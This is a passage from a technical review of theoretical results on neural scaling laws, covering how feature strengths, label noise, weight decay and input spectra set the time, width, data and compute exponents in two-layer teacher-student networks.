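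A random student neuron starts with an overlap u of about 1/√d, which is 0.022 for d = 2,048. At such small overlaps, only the lowest-degree term matters, and its contribution to the gradient is proportional to u^(j−1), where j is the information exponent. This factor is 1 for j = 1, 0.022 for j = 2, and about 0.00001 for j = 4. Ren and colleagues require an even activation function with j above 2, so their plateaus are very long.

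For the degree-four polynomial, let p = u² be the squared overlap of a student neuron with a feature of strength a. Under gradient flow it follows

dp/dt = 8a p² (1 − p)

While p is small the last factor hardly matters, and the solution is

p(t) = 1 / (1/p(0) − 8at)

This expression becomes infinite at the blow-up time t* = 1/(8a p(0)). The true overlap cannot exceed 1, but the formula describes the approach to t* well. The overlap p has only doubled halfway to t*, and it has grown tenfold by 90 per cent of t* and a hundredfold by 99 per cent. If p(0) = 1/2,048, a hundredfold increase still leaves p below 0.05. The climb from 0.05 to 0.95 then takes little more than 1 per cent of t*.

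The neuron's early progress in direction doesn't reduce the loss noticeably, because the neuron is still too short to affect the output. Its squared length grows at the rate 4ap², which is negligible until the direction is nearly right. By the time p reaches 0.99, the squared length has grown only about tenfold from a tiny starting value. It then rises quickly to a, and the loss drops by an amount proportional to a².

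Other information exponents change how the waiting time depends on d. An exponent of 4 gives a time proportional to d, and an exponent of 6 gives a time proportional to d². In all these cases, the waiting time is inversely proportional to the strength a.

### Adding up the steps

If all features start with similar overlaps, the student learns feature k at a time proportional to 1/a_k, which is k^s. The additive rule with τ = s gives

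q_t = (2s−1)/s

A student with m neurons can learn about m features. (The exact requirement has an extra logarithmic factor, because each feature needs some student neuron that happens to start reasonably close to it.) The loss from the features it has no room for is proportional to m^(1−2s), so

q_m = 2s − 1

For a fixed compute budget C = mt, the best split balances the two parts of the loss, t^(−(2s−1)/s) and m^(−(2s−1)). This requires t ∝ m^s. Compute then grows as m^(1+s), and

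q_C = (2s−1)/(1+s)

The width exponent is the same as in the parity model, but the time exponent is twice as large because rarity and weakness slow learning differently. A skill that appears a quarter as often adds a quarter as much to the loss, and its average gradient is also a quarter as large. A feature with half the strength also adds a quarter as much to the loss, but its gradient is half as large, so the network learns it sooner than a rare skill that adds the same amount to the loss.

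With s = 0.8, the exponents are q_t = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, q_m = 0.6 and q_C = 0.6/1.8 = 1/3. Halving the loss takes about 2.5 times the training time and 3.2 times the width, or 8 times the compute. Width should grow as C^0.56 and training time as C^0.44.

Ren and colleagues simulated this case with d = 2,048, a teacher of 1,024 neurons, the degree-four activation and students of several widths. The first few features produced visible steps. The curves then became smooth and finally levelled off at a loss set by the student's width. The best loss for each amount of compute fell with a slope slightly steeper than the predicted 1/3, which Ren and colleagues attribute to the finite number of teacher neurons. The formula sums over infinitely many features. With only 1,024, the remaining loss is about 6 per cent lower after ten features have been learned and 25 per cent lower after a hundred, so the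 measured curve bends downwards.

The simulation used gradient descent on the exact average loss, so it tests whether the steps add up as predicted, but not how random samples affect the result. It also goes beyond the proof, because its teacher has 1,024 neurons, half of d, and the theorem covers only teachers with at most d^c neurons for some small constant c.

Even in theory, the power law holds only from when the student learns the first feature until it learns the last. Training time grows by a factor of P^s over that period, or 256 in the simulation. When s is below 1/2, there is no such power law. Most of the squared strength is then in the weak features, and the student needs a width roughly proportional to the teacher's before the loss becomes small.

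### Why the features do not interfere

This sum treats each feature as if the student learned it separately, but every teacher neuron contributes to every label, a student neuron can turn towards several teacher directions at once, and all student neurons share the same error. Ren and colleagues had to show that these effects stay small throughout training.

Early on, all student neurons are so short that the student's output is close to zero. The error is then nearly equal to the target, and each neuron turns independently of the others. Its overlaps with many teacher directions grow at the same time, but the p² law turns a small lead into a large one. Suppose a neuron starts with equal overlaps with two features, one 90 per cent as strong as the other. When the overlap with the stronger feature blows up, the squared overlap with the weaker one has grown only tenfold, to about 0.005 for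 d = 2,048.

Later, once a neuron points along v_k and its squared length has reached a_k, the student reproduces that part of the target, so feature k drops out of the error and no longer contributes to any neuron's gradient. Another neuron that was slowly turning towards v_k stops doing so and can still learn a different feature. Tensor decomposition algorithms include a deliberate step like this, called deflation, which subtracts each component after finding it. Here, training on the squared error has this effect automatically.

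To find the order of learning, one picks the pair of teacher and student neurons with the largest product of strength and initial squared overlap (for the degree-four activation), removes both, and repeats. Random initialization therefore affects the order somewhat, but not the exponents.

Earlier analyses mostly assumed that all features had about the same strength, which rules out a power law. One analysis that allowed unequal strengths studied training the first layer to maximise the correlation between output and label, so strong features stayed in the objective after the student had found them. Its guarantee required a student width that grows exponentially with the inverse of the weakest strength. Ren and colleagues need only polynomial training time and a student slightly wider than the number of features to be learned.

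### Step size and the number of samples

Under online SGD, each example gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. The noise matters most at the start, when the squared overlap is only about 1/d. For an information exponent of 4, a rough calculation shows how small the step size η must be.

1. Learning a feature of strength a takes about T = d/(ηa) steps.
2. Over T steps the noise changes the squared overlap by about η√(T/d), which equals √(η/a).
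3. This has to stay below the initial value of 1/d, so η can be at most about a/d².
4. The number of steps is then about d³/a².

Weaker features thus need smaller steps as well as more time at any given step size. (The full proof uses a somewhat smaller η still, because noise must not overturn the narrow leads that decide which neuron learns which feature.)

In a single run with a constant step size, the loss falls with exponent q_t. But if the number of samples n is known in advance, it is wasteful to choose a step size small enough for features that n samples cannot reach. The best choice suits feature K, the weakest one within reach. Since a_K ∝ K^(−s), reaching it takes n ∝ K^(2s) samples, and the remaining loss is proportional to K^(1−2s). Hence

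q_n = (2s−1)/(2s)

This exponent is half of q_t, or 0.375 for s = 0.8, even though tuning the step size lowers the loss. A run with a very small constant step size has a steep loss curve, but the curve begins to fall late because even the strongest features take many steps to learn. At smaller budgets, runs with a step size tuned to the budget reach a lower loss with the same number of samples. This advantage disappears only at the budget for which the small step size is optimal. When each point on a scaling plot is the final loss of a separate, well-tuned run, the plot's exponent should be compared with q_n.

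Ren and colleagues call the tuned law unstable because its step size is too large for the student to learn the features beyond K. They leave open whether gradually decreasing the step size could make a single run follow the tuned law throughout. The parity model has the same value of q_n, which there comes from how rarely the weaker skills occur. Defilippis and colleagues proved in 2026 that no method can recover the features with a better exponent for a related class of targets, whose neurons do have a degree-two part.

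These are the exponents for several values of s:

| s | q_t | q_m | q_n | q_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

This would not work with fixed features. The inputs have no preferred direction, so the initial kernel does not distinguish strong features from weak ones. For a degree-four target, a kernel method needs on the order of d⁴ samples, whereas the feature-learning network needs d³ times a power of the teacher's width.

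### Quadratic neurons

Common activation functions have information exponents of at most 2. ReLU and its smooth variant GELU have an exponent of 1 but also contain a degree-two part. Ben Arous and colleagues therefore studied the quadratic activation z² − 1, whose information exponent is 2. With this activation, the plateau is much shorter, and its length is proportional to the logarithm of d.

The argument for separate learning fails in this case because squared overlaps now grow exponentially, at a rate proportional to strength, and a small lead is no longer decisive. In the earlier example, where one feature has 90 per cent of the other's strength, separate exponential growth would take the squared overlap with the weaker feature to about 0.47, instead of 0.005, by the time the stronger one is learned. Mixing the student's weight vectors by any rotation also leaves its output unchanged,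 so no neuron belongs to a particular feature. Ben Arous and colleagues instead measure how much of the direction v_k lies in the space that all the student's neurons span. This alignment runs from 0 to 1.

The alignments are the diagonal entries of a matrix G, whose off-diagonal entries describe how the features are entangled. With Λ the diagonal matrix of strengths, and leaving out a constant, gradient flow gives a matrix Riccati equation:

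dG/dt = ΛG + GΛ − 2GΛG

If G starts diagonal, it stays diagonal, and the equation splits into a separate one for each feature, dg_k/dt = 2a_k g_k(1 − g_k), whose solution is an S-shaped curve. A random start is not diagonal, so the features affect one another, and the alignment with a feature can fall for a while before it rises again.

The proof gets around this by bounding the true solution between two simpler ones. For symmetric matrices, "A is at least as large as B" means that A − B has no negative eigenvalue. The Riccati equation preserves this order, so a solution that starts at least as large as another stays at least as large. Ben Arous and colleagues place the random starting matrix between two diagonal ones, for which they can solve the equation explicitly. As d grows, the upper and lower solutions converge to the same staircase, so the true solution does too. Feature k reaches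 full alignment at a time proportional to k^s log d, so τ = s again. The time exponent (2s−1)/s and the width exponent 2s − 1 are the same as for long plateaus.

However, the steps are less sudden at any realistic input length, where neighbouring features overlap in time. The wait before each rise is only about log d times as long as the rise, or about 8 times for d = 3,200. The theorem deals with the limit of infinite d and, for s above 1/2, also holds the student's width constant while d grows.

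The proof for online SGD covers a modified algorithm that makes the student's weight vectors orthogonal and of length one after each step. A separate fine-tuning stage then fits the strengths. Up to logarithmic factors, this algorithm needs about d samples, compared with d² for a kernel method. Ben Arous and colleagues conjecture that ordinary SGD follows the same law, and their simulation of ordinary online SGD with s = 1, d = 3,200 and 2,400 teacher neurons shows a power law.

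They also tested activation functions that the theory does not cover, using gradient descent on the average loss with d = 5,000. For a mixture of the first two Hermite polynomials, the measured time exponent was 1.08 at s = 1, where the quadratic theory predicts 1, and 1.38 at s = 1.5, where it predicts 1.33. They picked the straight part of each curve by eye, so these numbers depend somewhat on judgement. With ReLU, the loss first dropped quickly as the network learned the linear part of the target, which depends on a single direction, the weighted sum of all the v_k. The loss then followed a power law close to the predicted one, until the slope changed again late in training. The higher-degree parts of ReLU probably caused this late change, since the mixture has no such parts and did not show it. A practical activation function can therefore give a loss curve with several slopes, only one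 of which the quadratic theory predicts.

### Other kinds of layer

Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, extend the quadratic case to other architectures. Many layers are sums of interchangeable units: the hidden neurons of a two-layer network, the heads of an attention layer, the channels of a convolution, or the experts in a mixture of experts. If such a layer is smooth and its weights are very small, then under a mild condition on its gradients its output is approximately

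f(x) = f_0(x) + Tr[W Wᵀ A(x)]

Here f_0(x) is the output at zero weights, W holds the weights of all units, and A(x) is a matrix that depends only on the input and the type of layer. For attention, the term containing A(x) involves only the value and output weights. The query and key weights, which determine where the layer attends, enter at a higher order, so to a first approximation the layer averages over its context.

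For these common layers, training then depends on the weights only through the matrix WWᵀ. When the data matrices A(x) share the same eigenvectors, the eigenvalues of WWᵀ follow the generalised Lotka–Volterra equation, which ecologists use to model competing species. In the cases that Ziyin and colleagues can solve feature by feature, each eigenvalue switches on at a time proportional to ln(1/ε) divided by its growth rate, where ε is the scale of the initial weights, so smaller initial weights move the steps further apart. If the growth rates fall as k^(−τ) and the drops in loss as k^(−2s), the time exponent is (2s−1)/τ, which is again the additive rule. Setting τ = s gives the result for quadratic neurons, and setting τ = 2s gives the result for parity tasks.

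This framework does not cover the long plateaus in Ren and colleagues' work, even though the exponents agree. This is because their student network separates the direction of each weight vector from its length, so it is not smooth at zero weights.

In experiments with initial weights of scale 0.01, the quadratic form closely tracked two-layer networks, convolutions and attention layers under plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam. It clearly deviated at a scale of 0.2. Ziyin and colleagues also built a network whose hidden neurons each receive one fixed wave as input, with power-law strengths. Its loss followed the predicted exponent in each of three settings. An ordinary network trained on the raw input to fit the same target showed no power law. Having many features is therefore not enough to produce a smooth curve. Their growth rates and strengths must also be suitably arranged, and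 the theory assumes this arrangement. The theory covers only training time and makes no prediction for model size, data or compute.

### What the proofs assume

Apart from the power-law strengths, the two proofs for teacher-student networks rely on assumptions about the data that real tasks do not satisfy.

The inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, so the order of learning depends only on the task. If some input directions varied more than others, the network might learn a weak feature along a high-variance direction before a strong one, and the learning time would no longer be a simple function of feature strength. Ren and colleagues suggest combining power laws in the inputs and in the task as a next step.

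Because the teacher's directions are orthogonal, a learned feature can drop out of the error without altering the rest. For quadratic neurons, this assumption loses no generality, since any set of teacher directions can be rewritten as an orthogonal set with different strengths. It is a restriction for other activation functions, where features that resemble one another could help or hinder each other's learning.

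The teacher is narrow relative to the input dimension d. Ren and colleagues limit its number of neurons to a small power of d, so that the combined effect of the irrelevant overlaps stays below the signal. Ben Arous and colleagues allow any power of d with an exponent below 1.

Finally, the labels contain no noise, so the randomness in the gradients comes only from the choice of inputs. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* drops the assumptions of a narrow teacher and noiseless labels, but it analyzes the best possible learner, not SGD. According to its heuristic calculation, features still become learnable one at a time, in sudden jumps, and q_n is still (2s−1)/(2s).

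## How do noise, regularisation and sample size set the data exponent?

The exponents for online SGD apply when the student receives a new, noiseless example at every step. If the student is instead trained to convergence on a fixed set of n noisy examples, with power-law strengths and a well-chosen penalty on large weights, its error falls as n^(−(2s−1)/(2s)). This exponent is half the one that gradient flow gives for training time. With a badly chosen penalty, the error on the same task can fall with a slope of 1 or 2, or even rise as the data set grows.

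Each label is now the teacher's output plus random noise of variance Δ. The noise is unpredictable, so it sets a floor on the error, like E in the language-model law. Below, "error" means the part above that floor, which is the average squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's noiseless output. The student minimises its total squared error on the n examples plus a weight decay penalty, which is λ times the sum of its squared weights. (Here λ is the strength of the penalty, not an eigenvalue.) Because the squared error is summed over the examples, a constant λ matters less as n grows.

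In *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, Defilippis, Xu and colleagues worked out the consequences for two kinds of student, both wide enough to represent the teacher exactly. They analysed the weights that minimise this objective, not how training reaches them.

### How weight decay selects features

The simpler student is a diagonal network, in which each hidden neuron receives one input coordinate. Its output is proportional to the sum of u_i w_i x_i, so it depends on the weights only through the products θ_i = u_i w_i. Many pairs of weights give the same product, and weight decay selects the pair with the smallest u² + w². Since u² + w² is never less than 2|uw|, and equals it only when |u| = |w|, that pair has two weights of equal magnitude. For θ = 0.09, u² + w² is 0.18 with weights 0.3 and 0.3, but 0.82 with 0.9 and 0.1. Once every pair minimises u² + w², the penalty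 is proportional to the sum of the |θ_i|.

Statisticians call linear regression with this penalty the LASSO. A penalty on θ² pulls a coefficient toward zero less strongly as it shrinks, so small coefficients stay nonzero. The pull of |θ| is constant, so the LASSO sets a coefficient to exactly zero when the data support it only weakly. Squared penalties on two layers of weights therefore select features, although neither layer does so by itself.

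In a quadratic network, each neuron squares its input w_j·x, so the output depends on the weights only through a d × d matrix S, the scaled sum of all the w_j w_jᵀ. The eigenvectors of S are the directions the student responds to, and the eigenvalues measure how strongly it responds. The eigenvalues are never negative, and their sum is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay therefore penalises every eigenvalue at the same rate and removes the weak ones, just as the LASSO removes weak coefficients. Training becomes low-rank matrix recovery, the standard signal-processing problem of finding a matrix with few important directions from n noisy measurements.

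In a diagonal network, the possible feature directions are fixed in advance, so training only has to estimate one number per feature. A quadratic network also has to learn each direction, which takes d numbers, so it needs about d times as many examples. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues therefore define an effective sample size, n_eff, equal to n for the diagonal network and n/d for the quadratic one. In terms of n_eff, the two networks follow nearly the same laws.

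### Signal against noise

In both cases, training produces weights as if it added random noise to each true strength, reduced the size of the result by a fixed amount, and set any size that fell below zero to zero. Up to constants, the noise has size √((Δ + ε)/n_eff), where ε is the student's error. The error appears because the features the student has not learned act as extra label noise while it learns the others.

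Suppose that Δ is much larger than ε. The data exponent then follows in three steps.

1. Feature k stands out if its strength k^(−s) exceeds the noise, which is about 1/√n_eff. The student therefore finds K ∝ n_eff^(1/(2s)) features.
2. The missing features contribute an error of K^(1−2s), which equals n_eff^(−(2s−1)/(2s)).
3. Each feature found still carries a squared error of about 1/n_eff. Together they contribute K/n_eff, which is the same power of n_eff as in step 2.

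If the labels have no noise, only ε obscures the weak features, and feature K is detectable when K^(−2s) exceeds ε/n_eff. Since ε is about K^(1−2s), this gives K ∝ n_eff, and the error falls as n_eff^(−(2s−1)). For s = 0.8, label noise lowers the data exponent from 0.6 to 0.375. With weak noise, the error curve should follow the steeper slope while ε exceeds Δ and the shallower one afterwards. For s = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the bend would come at an n_eff of roughly 100.

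These steps assume that the student does not fit noise in any direction where it has learned no signal, and whether this holds depends on λ.

### The learning curve with weak weight decay

With s = 1, inputs of length d = 1,000 and a very small λ, a quadratic student learns nothing until n_eff reaches about 1, and its error stays flat. The error then falls as n_eff^(−1/2), as derived above.

This good phase is short because the student also fits some of the noise, which adds an error that grows as (n_eff/d)^(2/5). This noise error overtakes the falling part of the error when n_eff is about d^(4s/(14s−5)), which for these values is d^(4/9), or about 22. The total error then rises with more data and peaks near n_eff = d, where the number of examples is comparable to the number of entries in S and the student has barely enough freedom to fit every label, including the noise. The height of the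 peak grows as λ^(−2/3), so a penalty a thousand times smaller makes the peak a hundred times higher. Machine-learning researchers call this rise and fall double descent.

Beyond the peak the error falls as d/n_eff, because the student now has noise in all d directions and each contributes about 1/n_eff. The slope is therefore 1 regardless of s. This is steeper than the earlier slope of 1/2, but the error starts much higher. At n_eff = 10,000 it is about 0.1 (again without constants), compared with 0.01 for a student that ignored the noise. The two errors become equal only at n_eff = d^(2s), a million in this example, when even the weakest feature stands out from the noise.

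### What the best weight decay achieves

The best λ sets the threshold just above the noise, so that it removes the noise and shrinks the real features as little as possible. This requires λ ∝ √(n_eff/d), up to logarithmic factors, so λ doubles when the data set quadruples. The error then falls as n_eff^(−(2s−1)/(2s)) until n_eff = d^(2s), with no peak, and as d/n_eff afterwards. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues find that no other method, however much computation it uses, could improve on these rates. Statisticians had already proved for the LASSO that the first rate is the best possible guarantee against a worst-case target.

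With too much weight decay, the student outputs zero until n_eff reaches λ√d. The error then falls as (λ√d/n_eff)^((2s−1)/s) while the threshold drops and the student learns one feature after another. If λ is very large, the student eventually learns every feature but shrinks them all by the same amount, and from then on the error falls as 1/n_eff². A data exponent of 2 can therefore be a sign of excessive regularisation.

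To test these laws, Defilippis, Xu and colleagues trained networks with d between 100 and 800, a noise variance of 0.5 and three settings of λ. The measured errors matched the theory in every phase, including the constants. The derivation is still heuristic, because it assumes that equations proved only for a fixed ratio of n_eff to d and a constant λ remain valid outside those conditions.

### Reading the phases from the weights

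For the quadratic network, the theory also predicts all the eigenvalues of S, and each part of the error shows up in their histogram. Learned noise forms a continuous hump, called the bulk, shaped like a semicircle cut off by the threshold. Learned features appear as outliers, which are isolated eigenvalues to the right of the bulk. Features too weak to stand out are hidden in the bulk or set to zero.

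With weak weight decay there are about (4n/(Δd))^(1/(2s)) outliers. For s = 1, Δ = 0.5 and n = 50d, this gives 20, and quadrupling the data gives 40. The count keeps growing even while the error rises towards its peak. The error rises because the learned noise grows faster than the benefit of the new features. The number of learned features is therefore a poor guide to a network's error unless one also knows how much noise it has fitted.

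| Weight decay | Range of n_eff | Error | Eigenvalues of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | below 1 | constant | mostly zero, with a remnant of noise |
| Weak | 1 to d^(4s/(14s−5)) | n_eff^(−(2s−1)/(2s)) | small bulk and a growing number of outliers |
| Weak | up to d | rises to a peak | the same, but the bulk dominates the error |
| Weak | d to d^(2s) | d/n_eff | bulk whose edge merges with the weakest outliers |
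| Weak | above d^(2s) | d/n_eff | near-copy of the teacher's power law |
| Strong | below λ√d | constant | all zero |
| Strong | above λ√d | (λ√d/n_eff)^((2s−1)/s) | outliers only, the rest zero |
| Very strong | above λd^(s+1/2) | (λd/n_eff)² | the teacher's power law, shifted towards zero |

In the quadratic network, the error starts to rise at the boundary d^(4s/(14s−5)). In the diagonal network, harmful overfitting begins when n_eff reaches a power of log d.

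The last column relates to an earlier finding by Charles Martin, Michael Mahoney and others that the eigenvalues of large trained networks' weight matrices often have power-law tails. In 2021 they argued that such tails accompany good performance on new data. In the quadratic model with the best weight decay, the spectrum likewise changes from a few outliers to a full power-law tail as the data grow and the error falls. If the teacher's strengths are k^(−s), the density of eigenvalues of size x falls as x^(−1−1/s), so in principle one could estimate s from the weights alone.

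But the tail in this model comes from the teacher, whose strengths are assumed to follow a power law. The theory explains how a power law passes from the task into the weights and when noise hides it, but not why a real task would contain one. A tail doesn't guarantee good regularisation either, since it also appears under very strong weight decay, where the error is well above the optimum.

### Optimal rates for a broader class of targets

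In *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (February 2026), Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues proved that the exponent is not specific to quadratic neurons. Their target is a sum of P one-dimensional functions along orthogonal directions, with strengths that follow a power law, and the labels are noisy. The functions may differ, but each must be even and contain a degree-two component.

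Detecting direction k takes about k^(2s)·d examples, and no method can do it with substantially fewer. For s = 1, the first direction takes about d examples, the tenth 100d and the hundredth 10,000d. For s above 1/2, the error in recovering the directions, each weighted by its squared strength, falls as (n/d)^(−(2s−1)/(2s)) until n/d reaches P^(2s), and then as Pd/n. For s below 1/2, the error stays roughly constant until n reaches about Pd.

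A simple method attains these rates without knowing the functions, their number or s. It weights each input's matrix x xᵀ by a function of the label, such as y/(1+|y|), and sums the results. If a neuron responds strongly to inputs that lie far along v_k in either direction, examples with high labels tend to be stretched along v_k, and the sum has an unusually large eigenvalue there. The excess is proportional to the strength, k^(−s). Random sampling spreads the other eigenvalues over a band whose width is proportional to √(d/n). The eigenvalue for direction k therefore leaves the band when k^(−s) exceeds a multiple of √(d/n), which gives n ∝ k^(2s)·d. In simulations with d = 2,000, P = 10 features and s = 1, the slope of the error changed near n/d = P^(2s) = 100.

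Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues also used this method to build a two-layer network. They used half of the data to find the directions, set the hidden weights to random mixtures of them, and fitted the output weights on the other half. They proved that the network's prediction error falls at the same rate. The proof does not cover ordinary training of both layers together, but the first steps of gradient descent from small weights do something similar. They repeatedly multiply each neuron's weight vector by a matrix of this kind, which turns the vector towards the leading eigenvectors.

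The claim of optimality is based on a lower bound for recovering the directions, and extending that bound to prediction error needs an additional assumption. The claim also applies to a limit in which the number of features stays fixed while d goes to infinity, and becomes large only afterwards.

For even functions without a degree-two part, the paper proves a slower law for approximate message passing, a widely studied algorithm that is the best of a large family of iterative methods. The law depends on the lowest power of the function that does contain a degree-two part, which is the square for the degree-four polynomial. The number of examples needed to find direction k then grows as k^(4s)·d, and the data exponent drops to (2s−1)/(4s), or 0.25 for s = 1. A learner with unlimited computing power would probably keep the exponent of 0.5, so the bottleneck here would be computation, not information.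 Ren and colleagues also get (2s−1)/(2s) for degree-four neurons, but their labels are noiseless, and the number of examples their online SGD needs starts at about d³ instead of d.

### Counting the learnable features

Nguyen and Barbier, in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (May 2026), reached the same data exponent with a different approach. Their teacher's width is a fixed fraction of d, which is closer to practical networks than a teacher with a handful of neurons. Their activation functions have no degree-two part, a class that includes all odd functions, such as tanh. They studied the error of an ideal student that has unlimited computing power and is given everything about how the data arise except the teacher's hidden weights. Statisticians call this error Bayes-optimal.

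The calculation isolates one feature at a time. From the point of view of feature i, whatever the student has not yet learned about the other features looks like additional random noise with variance ε. The problem then reduces to learning a single neuron of strength a_i with noise Δ + ε. Such a neuron is learnable only if

(n/d) · a_i² / (Δ + ε) > a threshold that depends on the activation function

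The ideal student's overlap with a feature is zero until the feature crosses the threshold, where it jumps to a substantial value. One equation per feature gives its overlap for a given ε, and another gives ε from all the overlaps. A computer can solve these equations together. As n grows, the features cross the threshold from strongest to weakest, so the error falls in a series of small drops.

With K learnable features and s above 1/2, the error is proportional to

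K · d/n

Each learnable feature adds about d/n to the error, and the error from the unlearnable ones is at most of the same order. While some features remain unlearnable, the number of learnable features, K, grows as (n/d)^(1/(2s)). For s = 1 and leaving out constants, n = 100d makes 10 features learnable and gives an error of 10/100 = 0.1. With n = 400d, 20 features are learnable and the error is 20/400 = 0.05, so four times the data halves the error. If there were no new features to learn, the same increase would cut the error to a quarter, as happens once K reaches the full width of the teacher. If the feature strengths fell exponentially rather than as a power law, K would grow only logarithmically and the error would fall almost as 1/n from early on.

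These results rest on assumptions that Nguyen and Barbier did not prove, mainly that the leftover noise is Gaussian and that a student feature overlaps noticeably with only one teacher feature. They checked the overlaps and errors against random sampling from the ideal student's distribution and found close agreement at d = 200. But the sampling started with the learnable features already in place, so it did not test the predicted value of K.

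K is also a guide to how wide a real student should be. The unlearnable features act as noise, so a student with extra neurons will fit them badly. Nguyen and Barbier used the Adam optimiser to train students on a 100-neuron teacher with d = 200 and s = 1. At 40,000 examples, a narrower student did better than one as wide as the teacher. For a given amount of data, the error fell with width roughly as m^(1−2s) up to a critical width, and then rose. Students with a width near K followed both predicted data exponents, but about 5 per cent of the weakest features stayed unlearned at large n. This was either because Adam has a higher learning threshold than the ideal student or because of the training settings. While more features were still being learned, the full-width student's error fell more steeply with n than that of the best-sized student, but it was higher throughout.

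### Why the time exponent is twice the data exponent

For gradient flow on noiseless data, Ben Arous and colleagues and Ren and colleagues found that learning feature k takes a time proportional to k^s. With noisy data, the number of examples needed to learn it grows as k^(2s). Under gradient flow, a feature half as strong takes twice as long to learn because its gradient is half as large. With noisy data, the noise has to be averaged out, and the average of n random errors shrinks only as 1/√n, so a feature half as strong needs four times as many examples. The loss left after learning K features scales as K^(1−2s) in both cases, so the exponents are (2s−1)/s for time and (2s−1)/(2s) for data.

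In online SGD, the random choice of examples produces this factor of two even without label noise. A similar factor appears in the fixed-data theory when λ is strong and constant. The threshold then falls as 1/n, and the error follows the steeper exponent (2s−1)/s. With s = 1, d = 10,000 and λ = 1, the error begins to fall from about 1 at n_eff = 100 and reaches 0.01 at n_eff = 10,000. If λ is instead tuned to each sample size, the error is already 0.1 at n_eff = 100 and falls with half the slope, reaching the same 0.01 at n_eff = 10,000. The error with constant λ is never lower than the tuned error, and matches it only at the sample size for which that λ is optimal. A run with a small constant step size behaves the same way.

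| Resource | Conditions | Exponent | s = 0.8 | s = 1 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | gradient flow, no noise | (2s−1)/s | 0.75 | 1 | proved |
| Data | online SGD, step size tuned to n, no label noise | (2s−1)/(2s) | 0.375 | 0.5 | proved |
| Data | noisy labels, best weight decay | (2s−1)/(2s) | 0.375 | 0.5 | heuristic; proved for recovering features in a related class |
| Data | noisy labels, constant strong weight decay | (2s−1)/s | 0.75 | 1 | heuristic |
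| Data | noiseless labels, best fit | 2s−1 | 0.6 | 1 | heuristic |
| Data | noisy labels, all features found | 1 | 1 | 1 | proved for a fixed number of features |

Four of these six laws have the same exponent at s = 1, a popular choice for simulations, so an experiment at that value cannot distinguish them. The coincidence can also confuse comparisons between papers. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues remark that their noiseless data exponent, 2s−1, agrees with the result of Ben Arous and colleagues. It matches the width exponent in that paper for every s, but the time exponent only for s = 1.

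Using the wrong row leads to wrong predictions for other exponents. Suppose a loss curve falls with a measured exponent of 0.3. If this is a time exponent, s is about 0.59 and the width exponent should be 0.18. If it is the data exponent of well-regularised students on noisy data, s is about 0.71 and the width exponent should be 0.43. Halving the part of the loss due to limited width would take about 50 times the width in the first case and about 5 times in the second.

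## What changes when the inputs have structure or the network has more layers?

Most of the feature-learning exponents so far assume a single hidden layer and inputs that vary equally in every direction. If the inputs have a power-law spectrum, the loss can follow a power law in training time even when all features are equally strong. Adding layers changes the data exponent on some tasks, including a simple model of next-token prediction, but not on others.

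### Inputs with a power-law spectrum

In most real data, some input directions vary much more than others. Neighbouring pixels of a photograph usually have similar brightness, so overall brightness varies far more than fine detail. Worschech and Rosenow (2025), in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, studied Gaussian inputs whose variance in the k-th direction is λ_k ∝ k^(−α), with α above 1 (they write α as 1 + β). The student learns by online SGD from a teacher with equally strong neurons, and only the student's hidden weights are trained.

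With linear activations, the hidden neurons add up to a single weight vector, so width has no effect. For a small step size η, the loss is

L(t) ∝ Σ λ_k e^(−2ηλ_k t)

This is the fixed-feature loss for a teacher whose weights are equally large in all directions. Such a teacher has a source exponent of β = 1 − 1/α, which is also the time exponent q_t. If the student can adjust its weights only along the K directions of highest variance, its final loss falls as K^(−(α−1)), which matches the size exponent αβ. For α = 2, the time exponent is 0.5 and the size exponent is 1.

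Once the student reaches the directions of lowest variance, the loss stops following a power law in time and falls exponentially. Worschech and Rosenow estimate that with α = 2 and 1,024 directions, the power law lasts while training time grows about 8,200-fold. They estimate α at about 1.3 for images from the CIFAR-5m dataset, which would give a time exponent of only 0.23.

For nonlinear activations, the analysis uses the error function, an S-shaped curve, and linearises the training equations near the perfect solution. When all input variances are equal and the student is as wide as the teacher, the loss falls exponentially late in training. With a power-law spectrum, it follows a power law, again with exponent 1 − 1/α. By this stage, each student neuron has paired with a teacher neuron, and only small errors along low-variance directions remain. Simulations gave the same exponent for ReLU,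 GELU, tanh and other activations.

This power law appears even in networks with just two hidden neurons, so it does not require a long list of ever weaker features. A measured time exponent of 0.5 could come from inputs with α = 2 or from features with s = 2/3. Varying the width could distinguish the two, because the loss should fall as m^(−1/3) if the features are responsible, whereas extra neurons should stop helping once the student has as many as the teacher if the inputs are. Worschech and Rosenow did not combine a power law in the inputs with one in the feature strengths. They did study students wider than their teachers, which follow a power law with exponent 2 even when the input variances are equal. With power-law inputs, these students took on the smaller exponent set by the inputs. The slower process may well determine the exponent in other combinations too.

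These tasks all have β below 1, so the theory of Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan would predict a better time exponent, 2β/(1+β), for a network that learns features. Worschech and Rosenow's student networks learn features without this gain, probably because their output weights are fixed, while the gain in the theory comes from growing output weights. In a separate test with one hidden neuron, Worschech and Rosenow also trained the output weight. With the error function as the activation, the exponent stayed the same. With ReLU, it rose from 0.50 to 0.72 at α = 2, where the formula gives 0.67, and from 0.60 to 0.77 at α = 2.5, where the formula gives 0.75. The match may be partly accidental, because a single output weight soon levels off.

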